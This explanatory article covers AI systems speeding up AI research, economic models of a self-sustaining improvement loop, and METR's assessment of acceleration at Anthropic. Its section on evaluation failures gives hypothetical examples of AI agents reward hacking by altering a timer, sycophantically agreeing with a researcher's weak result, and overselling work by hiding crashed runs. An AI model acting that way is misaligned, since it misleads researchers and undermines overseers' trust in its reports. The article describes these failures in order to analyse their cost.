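# AI that speeds up AI research, and how evaluation failures could slow it

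## How AI research is done, and where judgement enters it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to write prose and computer code in response to instructions. Such a model can draft the code for an experiment, run it and write up the results. If the experiment leads to a better model, that model can help with the next round. Mathematicians and philosophers have considered this possibility since the 1960s, and by 2026 it had become ordinary practice. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the leading developers, that AI is now involved in most of their coding or technical work.

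How much this speeds up AI progress depends on the models' skill, the supply of computer chips, and judgement. A person or program has to tell good research from research that only looks good. Making one model requires many thousands of these judgements.

### One turn of the cycle

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training means showing the model examples, or setting it tasks, and adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch to bring the output closer to what the developers want. Researchers call the amount of calculation this takes training compute, and companies supply it by running specialised chips for weeks or months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the human work around a training run into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines, overseeing the run) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting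 the results, choosing what to try next).

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if its training text were ordered from easiest to hardest. Her team has more ideas like this than it has the chips to test, so it has to choose among them. Skill in making that choice is called research taste.

Someone must then change the program that feeds text to the model. A few years ago they would have written the change themselves, but now they would more likely describe it to an AI agent, a model that can run programs and act on the results without waiting for a person at each step. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May 2026.

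She cannot try the idea on a full-size model, because a single training run at that size can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note. Instead, she compares two small models trained on the same text in different orders. Experiments like hers use most of a developer's research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and 90 per cent for experiments. It reports similar ratios for Chinese companies. How useful these experiments are depends on how well researchers interpret the results.

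Interpreting the result is harder than it sounds. Suppose the model trained on the ordered text makes slightly fewer errors. That difference could be chance, because training starts from random numbers and even two runs with identical settings differ a little. The comparison may also have been unfair, for example if the researcher spent a week adjusting the new version and no time on the old one. Anthropic lists knowing "which results to trust" among the things that people, for now, do better than its models.

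If she believes the result, the team has to decide whether to scale it up. There is generally little evidence on how well small-scale results predict large-scale ones. Chan and colleagues write that experiments that use little compute may reveal little about what works at the largest sizes, but that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases. They call for more data to settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year when tested at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models, which suggests that small tests can also understate an improvement.

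Anthropic recently gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The score measured how much of the gap the agents closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. Their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so the score, though accurate on the test, was a poor guide to what would happen at full scale.

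Ideas that survive go into the next big training run together with many others. When the run ends, the company's staff and agents start using the new model, including in the next set of experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can use a software improvement in further research almost at once, whereas a better chip requires years of manufacturing and construction first.

Researchers measure the combined effect of accepted ideas as algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. An idea that halves the compute doubles the efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, as a yardstick. The time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 did fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. A developer can get a better model by buying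 more compute or by finding ideas that make the same compute go further, and AI research assistants help with the second.

### Benchmarks and graders

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In SWE-bench, a well-known example, the model receives a real codebase and bug report, and the task counts as solved if the model's fix passes the project's own tests. In CORE-Bench, the model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the findings. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once models score close to 100 per cent, at which point it no longer separates good models from better ones. According to Anthropic, CORE-Bench went from a success rate of roughly 20 per cent to saturation in fifteen months.

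Scores of this kind are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers to make text like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a test program, another model or a person. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the variant behind much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics, in which a program can check automatically whether the answer is right. This variant doesn't require people to write out solutions, which matters when human examples are running short. Salvaggio objects that automatic checking confines both training and measurement to problems that fit on a test, and that progress on those problems does not necessarily bring progress on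 the rest of what research requires.

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic calls this a miniature version of an experimental research loop. It is one, but it leaves out a large part of research, because people decided in advance what counts as success.

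### Where a wrong verdict does its damage

Evaluation affects a model's development at two stages. During training, a grader's scores shape how the model tends to behave. Between training runs, judgements about experiments determine which ideas go into the next model.

An error in the grader's scores produces a worse research assistant. For example, if the tests for a coding exercise never try an empty file, an attempt that ignores empty files scores as well as one that handles them, and probably takes less work, so training makes the careless habit more likely. Months later, the model repeats the habit in a researcher's experiment, where no one thinks to look for it.

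When a team wrongly judges an experiment a success, a bad idea goes into the next model. The company may notice only that the new model is a little weaker than expected, and since dozens of other changes went in at the same time, tracing the cause can take more compute than the idea was supposed to save. Rejecting an idea that would have worked is even harder to notice. To illustrate how the two errors combine, suppose that 10 of 100 proposals are real improvements, and that the team's test passes 8 of those 10 but also 9 of the other 90. The test is right about 89 of the 100 proposals, yet more than half of the 17 it passes are worthless. If an AI assistant supplies ten times as many proposals of the same quality, ten times as many good and bad ones will pass unless the testing improves.

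The two kinds of error can also make each other worse, because models now do some of the judging. Anthropic has one copy of Claude decide whether another's coding session succeeded, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the company's code before they go in. Looking back, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If lax grading in training produces a lenient reviewer, that reviewer will also be lenient when it judges the next model's code. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) write in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment" (quoted in Salvaggio).

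An evaluation failure occurs when the score or verdict on a piece of work differs from its real value. Some failures are accidents, such as a noisy measurement. Others come from how the model behaves. Chan and colleagues list cheating on tasks and misrepresenting work among the weaknesses of current systems.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, without doing the task. For example, a researcher asks an agent to make a training program run faster, and the agent alters the timer instead. The logged time falls, but the program runs no faster.

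Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true. Suppose the researcher with the hunch about easy text shows the assistant a chart with two barely distinguishable lines, says she thinks the new method is winning, and asks for a second opinion. The assistant agrees, which leaves her with a mistaken belief even though no score has changed.

Overselling means presenting incomplete or faulty work as a success, and it can happen without any cue from the listener. For example, an agent might plan five repeat runs, have three crash, and report a consistent improvement in its summary without mentioning the crashes. The two remaining runs may be sound, but a reader who knew about the other three would have asked for more runs.

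All of this is easier to catch on some tasks than on others. A task is hard to check when no program can score its result and experts can judge it only slowly or with disagreement. A common example is deciding which of two research directions should get the next quarter's compute, since the result may take a year to arrive and the team never tests the direction it rejected. Technical tasks also vary widely in how hard they are to check. Cunningham and colleagues contrast making a finished model cheaper to run, which a team can verify easily, with redesigning a model's basic architecture, which is much harder to verify. They expect AI to help more with the first, though they argue this from first principles and ask for data on it.

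### Good's machine and a disputed term

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, described machines that improve machines in 1965, before any system could attempt it. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make."

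Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for this process, and Cunningham and colleagues think he may have coined it in 2001. He meant feedback in which each improvement keeps leading to more. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he describes a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a single bond that pays $500 a year, and believes he has discovered compound interest. The man's income rises once and stays there. It would compound only if he kept reinvesting the payments. A program that speeds itself up once is like the single bond. The economist Robin Hanson replied that "recursive" could mean either a loop in which each thing helps the next to grow or growth that accelerates, and that the loop does not guarantee the acceleration.

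Hanson's distinction has lasted, but it did not produce agreement. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated Good's thesis as a question about returns, asking how much additional thinking power a system gains by using what it has to improve itself. If the returns are poor, the process fizzles out. Evidence could now bear on a claim that Good had made with the word "unquestionably", but the vocabulary did not settle. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, listed usages since 1965 and found that writers coined most of the terms once and never used them again.

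Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, distinguish three current meanings of "recursive self-improvement". Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, use it for any case in which a model's abilities help improve models. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the phrase almost as broadly, including cases where humans still do nearly all the work. Others use it only for full automation, as Anthropic does when it describes a system that designs and develops its own successor without people. A third group requires growth faster than exponential, meaning that each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before.

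The significance of a headline about recursive self-improvement depends on which meaning it uses. On the broadest reading, recursive self-improvement has existed for a long time, since programmers have always used software to write software. On the second, Anthropic says "we are not there yet." The second and third meanings do not necessarily go together. AI could take over all of the research and progress could still slow down, if new ideas became harder to find faster than AI improved at finding them. Progress could also speed up while people still chose the directions and judged the results. Jack Clark, a co-author of the Anthropic piece, distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the labs' productivity compounds; Cunningham records both.

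Cunningham and colleagues decline to use the term in a technical sense. They describe a core feedback loop in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models find better algorithms faster. They ask whether that loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute.

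## The feedback loop and the condition for it to sustain itself

Better models find improvements faster, but each improvement can be found only once and the remaining ones tend to be harder, which works against the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues express the balance between these two effects as a single inequality. They start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 and add AI to it.

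### From research labour to a loop

In Jones's model, the rate of discovery depends on how much research people are doing and how much they have already discovered. For AI, the stock of past discoveries is algorithmic efficiency, and a discovery is anything that raises it. Past discoveries can make new ones easier, as when a cheaper training method lets a team run more experiments. They can also leave fewer discoveries to make. For example, developers gained efficiency by deleting duplicated pages from their training text, which is a gain they can't repeat.

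An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay the same. The self-feedback elasticity measures how the rate of new discoveries responds to the stock of old ones. If it is 0.4 and algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, the same number of researchers will find new improvements 0.4 per cent faster.

The dividing line for the self-feedback elasticity is 1, because growth is measured relative to the current level. Suppose a lab's algorithms have an efficiency of 100 and the lab adds 50 in a year, a growth rate of 50 per cent. Once efficiency reaches 200, the lab must add 100 a year to keep growing at that rate. With an elasticity of 0.4, it adds only about 66, so growth slows to 33 per cent even though the yearly gain is larger than before. Economists find that this elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture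 to semiconductors, so steady growth has needed ever more researchers. Estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1.

The core feedback loop adds another route from old discoveries to new ones, with two links. Efficiency-to-capabilities is how strongly better algorithms raise a model's capabilities, and capabilities-to-discovery is how strongly those capabilities speed up the search for further improvements. An assistant whose results people have to redo contributes less to discovery, so evaluation failures would weaken the loop at this point. Because the links form a chain, their elasticities multiply. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is then:

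self-feedback + (efficiency-to-capabilities × capabilities-to-discovery) > 1

The condition holds human labour and training compute fixed, as the definition of self-sustaining acceleration requires.

In an invented example, self-feedback is 0.4, efficiency-to-capabilities is 0.8 and capabilities-to-discovery is 0.5. The loop contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, adding self-feedback brings the total to 0.8, and growth fizzles out. If models become more useful in research and capabilities-to-discovery rises to 0.9, the loop contributes 0.72 and the total is 1.12. The table shows the effect on a lab whose efficiency took 12 months to double the first time.

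| Capabilities-to-discovery | Total | First doubling | Eleventh doubling | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 12 months | 48 months | Fizzling out |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 12 months | 12 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 12 months | about 5 months | Self-sustaining acceleration |

Efficiency keeps rising in all three cases. "Fizzling out" means only that each doubling takes longer than the one before. Economists call the steady case a knife-edge because a total even slightly above or below 1 produces one of the other two cases.

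A loop that falls short of the threshold can still speed up growth substantially. If the number of human researchers keeps growing at a constant rate, the long-run growth rate of efficiency in this model is inversely proportional to the gap between the total and 1. In the example, the weaker version of the loop shrinks that gap from 0.6 without AI to 0.2, so the same rate of hiring sustains growth three times as fast. At that strength, however, the loop can't keep growth going after the hiring stops.

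### Fifteen per cent against nine

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition so that they can put real numbers into it. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into one quantity, research effort. The condition is then that the product of three terms must exceed 1. The first term, the return to research, is how fast efficiency grows relative to research effort, and it already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. The second is how much research effort rises when models become more capable. The third is efficiency-to-capabilities, as before.

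The paper sets the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For capabilities it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Across models, each doubling of training compute is associated with about 4.5 more ECI points, which is an elasticity of 6.5 in the units of the condition. No good estimate exists for the remaining term, so the paper solves for the value needed to meet the condition, which is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15.

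For the feedback loop to sustain itself, one more ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. That much extra effort eventually makes algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, which adds about one more ECI point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On this calibration, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

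The comparison figure comes from the roughly 16-point gain between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold productivity gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, each point gained would lead to a little over half a point more, and a one-off gain of one point would eventually grow to about 2.3 points in total. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold productivity gain over the same period.

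Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Each input is weak, and the errors bias the result in different directions.

The fourfold gain comes from a survey of the company's staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also measures the productivity of people, who are only one input to research, so total research effort must have risen by less. Both points suggest that the true average is below 9 per cent. But an average over 16 points does not show whether the return changed along the way. A return that rose steadily from 3 per cent per point to 15 would have the same average and would now be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

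The threshold also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency and research inputs are growing. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. The paper also cites a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole training process. With that figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7 per cent, which is below 9 per cent and reverses the conclusion. Faster growth in research inputs raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but the calibration leaves this out because nobody outside the company knows how large that share is. If research inputs were growing ninefold a year, the threshold would be about 30 per cent.

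Estimating the missing term another way gives a more pessimistic result. Older estimates imply that a one-point gain in ECI is worth about as much as having 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers of the previous quality. If developers spend their money efficiently, the effect on total research effort is this figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI workers. For the effect to reach 15 per cent, that share would have to be at least half. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on the share and think it is still low compared with spending on salaries and experiments.

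The calibration therefore gives some reason to doubt that the loop was sustaining itself by mid-2026, but it supports very little confidence about 2027. Chan and colleagues rely on it and conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

### Inputs that could run short

The elasticities may not stay constant. Research uses several inputs together, and if one of them stops growing, adding more of the others may help less and less. Economists call such inputs complements.

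Human labour could limit the speed of research if AI helps with only part of the process. If AI reduces the time needed for four-fifths of a project's work to almost nothing, but people do the remaining fifth at their old speed, the project finishes about five times as fast, and making the AI even faster barely helps. Cunningham and colleagues expect a similar pattern, which they call growth spurts, within the algorithms. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI can improve only one of them, efficiency can at most double. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can only become twice as fast.

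There is some direct evidence that current agents run out of ideas. METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model and compared their progress with what people achieve for the same money. The agents found their first optimisations cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while returns to spending on people fell much more slowly. The task is narrow, and a better agent may level off later. Still, the result suggests that a developer cannot keep making discoveries just by running the same agent for longer.

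Training compute may also limit the loop because some efficiency gains depend on it. The calibration treats a doubling of efficiency as equivalent to a doubling of chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this by retraining older model designs with and without particular innovations, and found that much of the benefit appears only at large scale. They accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, while only a factor of about 2.6 was available at any size.

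If that pattern always holds, a loop with fixed chips eventually stalls. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capabilities equal training compute multiplied by either compute or efficiency, whichever is smaller. With compute at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capabilities, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect. However, the pattern may exist only because developers have had more chips every year and so looked for methods that use more chips well. With a fixed supply, they or their AI systems might look for methods suited to it, and past progress would then be a poor guide to whether the loop stalls.

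The evidence on data is also divided. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies less on human-written text. It suits AI research better than biology, because an agent can quickly test many changes to a training program. Some argue that most so-called algorithmic progress has been progress in data, such as better filtering. Filtering gives a one-time boost, but AI systems may be able to keep designing new training tasks for as long as developers can use them.

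In practice, developers don't hold compute fixed. More capable models earn more revenue, revenue buys chips, and chips help produce more capable models. With these economic loops, AI progress could accelerate even if the core loop were too weak to make it do so alone. However, the economic loops run more slowly because they require building factories and power supplies, and they depend on political consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

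### Whether AI labour can replace compute

The sharpest disagreement is over compute for experiments. A company with a million AI researchers and no more chips than before would have far more ideas than it could test. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, calls this one of the strongest objections to the view that software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion.

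How serious the compute bottleneck is depends on how easily labour can stand in for compute. Economists often describe this with a formula containing a parameter, ρ (rho). If ρ is zero or higher, adding labour can keep raising output without limit, but if ρ is negative, a fixed supply of compute sets a ceiling. By the same note's calculation, an unlimited supply of superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times faster if ρ is −0.2. If ρ is −1 and labour and compute have equal weight in the formula, the ceiling is only twice the present pace.

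Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute compute for researchers. When chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a company should shift its spending heavily towards chips if it can easily substitute one for the other, but not if it needs them in fixed proportions. The results were inconclusive, with estimates ranging from fixed proportions to easy substitution. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. Compute is a much weaker limit if small experiments remain informative.

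Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more optimistic about the strength of the loop. They argue that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips can support more and more of them, and that once AI does all the research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The three-part condition is then simpler. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, the return to research only has to exceed 1. Eth and Davidson estimate that it is between 1 and 4. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI, and calculate that if returns stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

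The qualification about nothing else getting in the way matters because estimates of this kind generally compare progress with the growth of research labour, during years when experiment compute was also growing. According to an automated summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), if compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort, holding it fixed cuts the returns about threefold, to below 1. The logic is sound, though the two-thirds figure is rough. A threefold cut would reduce the central estimates above from 1.2 to 0.4 and from 1.9 to about 0.6.

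AI progress has continued even as the ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude, which is hard to reconcile with a very negative ρ. Careful experimental design can also extract more from each run. But the historical evidence is much weaker if progress depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, because those models have also grown, and training them takes up much of the added compute.

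A developer could narrow the range of credible answers by randomly giving some teams more compute and others more staff or AI labour, then comparing what they produce. Until someone does so, that range includes both a loop that stalls early and one that speeds up progress many times over.

### The time each round takes

The equations so far treat feedback as continuous, so every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. If the elasticities are constant and total more than 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. In the example with a total of 1.12, each takes about 8 per cent less time, and infinitely many doublings fit into about twelve and a half years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Few if any researchers expect that literally to happen, but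 the shape of the curve influences forecasts of what happens well before capabilities would become infinite.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this shape is harder to achieve than the equations imply. An improvement can contribute to the next one only after it has gone into a model and that model has finished training. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If each generation takes at least three months, at most 50 fit into the twelve and a half years. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite, however large the steps become.

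For the result to be infinite, the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough that all the generations together take a finite time. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described such a case in 1985. If digital researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, they then run twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. When generations shrink this fast, the gain from each one can even decrease, as long as the gains still add up without limit. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring the generation time close to zero. Agents can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes a better researcher, and rewriting it would soon stop yielding gains. New pretraining methods take months, and a successor to today's chip-printing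 machines could take decades.

Growth with a minimum generation time can still be faster than exponential. Ord considers a three-stage sequence plausible. First, AI would shorten the generations and the growth rate would rise. Once the generations reached their minimum length, growth would continue at a fast but constant exponential rate. Finally, capabilities would level off near some limit. He also warns that none of this makes the process safe. A constant tenfold speed-up is not an explosion in the mathematical sense, but it produces a decade of progress every year.

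Ord's argument also limits what we could learn from the 15 per cent threshold, even with perfect data. An elasticity above 1 over some range is evidence of acceleration in that range, but whether the acceleration continues depends on the elasticity at levels of capability no one has reached. Improvement can stay slightly more than proportional to current ability forever without growth becoming infinite, and a loop whose elasticity is measured below 1 today can strengthen later. Ord therefore suggests that policymakers consider requiring developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

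### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

The single quantity called capabilities also combines two kinds of AI progress. In models built on Jones's, research effort is one total, so enough first-year students can match the best researcher in the field. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects this and divides research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. AI progress can then increase the share of tasks that AI can perform, which Tadepalli calls capability, or the amount of work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it already performs, which he calls efficiency. This efficiency concerns inference compute, which runs finished models, so it differs from the training efficiency discussed in earlier sections.

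AI's ability to do new tasks can't substitute for reductions in the computing power it needs per task, or vice versa. If AI needs less computing power per task but learns no new tasks, the tasks that only people can do determine the pace. If it learns new tasks but needs as much computing power for each, the same chips must handle more tasks and do less of each. In Tadepalli's model, each kind of progress has its own return to research. The slower kind determines the long-run outcome, so progress accelerates in the long run only if both returns exceed 1.

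For efficiency, he compares growth of about 2.5-fold a year with growth of about 2.4-fold in research staff, which gives a return of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of its growth to better software and the rest to more compute. He estimates how research work is spread across short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 per cent of the remaining work that only humans could do before. This gives a return of 3.45.

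Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges that span the published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of them, and the return to efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 per cent. He cautions that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The growth of efficiency alone accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. Estimates from his four sources range from 9 per cent a year to more than threefold a year, and the lowest counts only the small part of past progress that did not depend on scale.

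The capability figure is also somewhat doubtful, because it relies on 96 tasks in METR's test suite to represent the work of an AI company. At the recent pace, four doublings take about 17 months and would leave less than 3 per cent of the human-only work out of reach. Yet figures cited by Chan and colleagues show that Anthropic's agents completed only 26 per cent of its research and development work with just high-level supervision in August 2026. Part of this gap is expected, because a company will not hand over a task that its model fails half the time. Another part probably arises because real research contains more long tasks than the test suite does. That would lower the return on capability, but the return would still be about 1.4 at the lowest value in Tadepalli's range for the spread of tasks, if the other inputs stay the same.

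Tadepalli's near-even result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop currently falls short. The 9 per cent is what better models have added to research so far, while people still did most of it. Tadepalli's condition concerns where past trends would lead if they continued until AI could do nearly everything. A loop can be too weak to sustain itself today and still be on such a path. Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments, so a developer could satisfy both of his conditions and still lack the chips to test its ideas.

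## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

The best evidence so far comes from inside one company, Anthropic. In METR's report of 5 November 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, most of the staff involved concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They think that AI's help with research is now probably the main reason. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate covers only tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

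### Eleven weeks of access

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. Anthropic turned down a few of their requests for data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

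The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they have risen about 1.9 times as fast since then (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Unreleased models account for part of this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had published lower estimates of the acceleration in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, including 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

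The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. An index like AECI also depends on an assumption about how difficulty is spread across the tasks. For example, going from 90 to 95 per cent on a test could be a larger or smaller advance than going from 50 to 55. Brinsa reports that other such assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

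The result also depends on the comparison group. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make some of the apparent acceleration a measurement error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case comparing it with them would hide some of its progress.

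A slow baseline period would also exaggerate the change, and METR thinks Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose a company normally gains 16 points a year but gained only 12 a year during the baseline period. If it then gains 24 points in a year, its pace is double the baseline but only 1.5 times normal.

Other weaknesses of the index could hide progress. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation. METR also found that AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where scores have not started rising much faster even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

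### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The remaining possible causes are AI assistance, hiring, better data and particular research breakthroughs. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without the additional help from AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one.

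The 80 per cent is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told the team that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Rodriguez explains that METR still gives AI most of the credit for the current pace because it doubts that hiring, new data or a breakthrough explains why the acceleration has lasted, although any of them could have started it.

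The timing fits the idea that AI caused the acceleration, which seems to have begun around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But many things were changing at the company at once, so a single change of pace is weak evidence about the cause. The interviews add a plausible mechanism. Brinsa cites a researcher who said that colleagues used to leave some ideas untested because the programming was too slow, and that with AI they now test far more.

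So far, AI has sped up AI research mostly by assisting human researchers. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although staff described early signs that it might soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar judgement on 30 November, writing that AI cannot yet build its own successor but "may be capable of it in the near future" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*).

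METR also looked for limits that might soon stop progress, and saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would do so in the next 12 months. This is weak evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments is about to stall the loop. But METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in its conclusion. Any of these inputs could also slow the acceleration without stopping progress.

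### The missing evidence

Readers cannot check much of this themselves. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which relied on evidence it could not show.

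Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public can only partly examine the benchmark trend and has to take the estimate of AI's share on trust.

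METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

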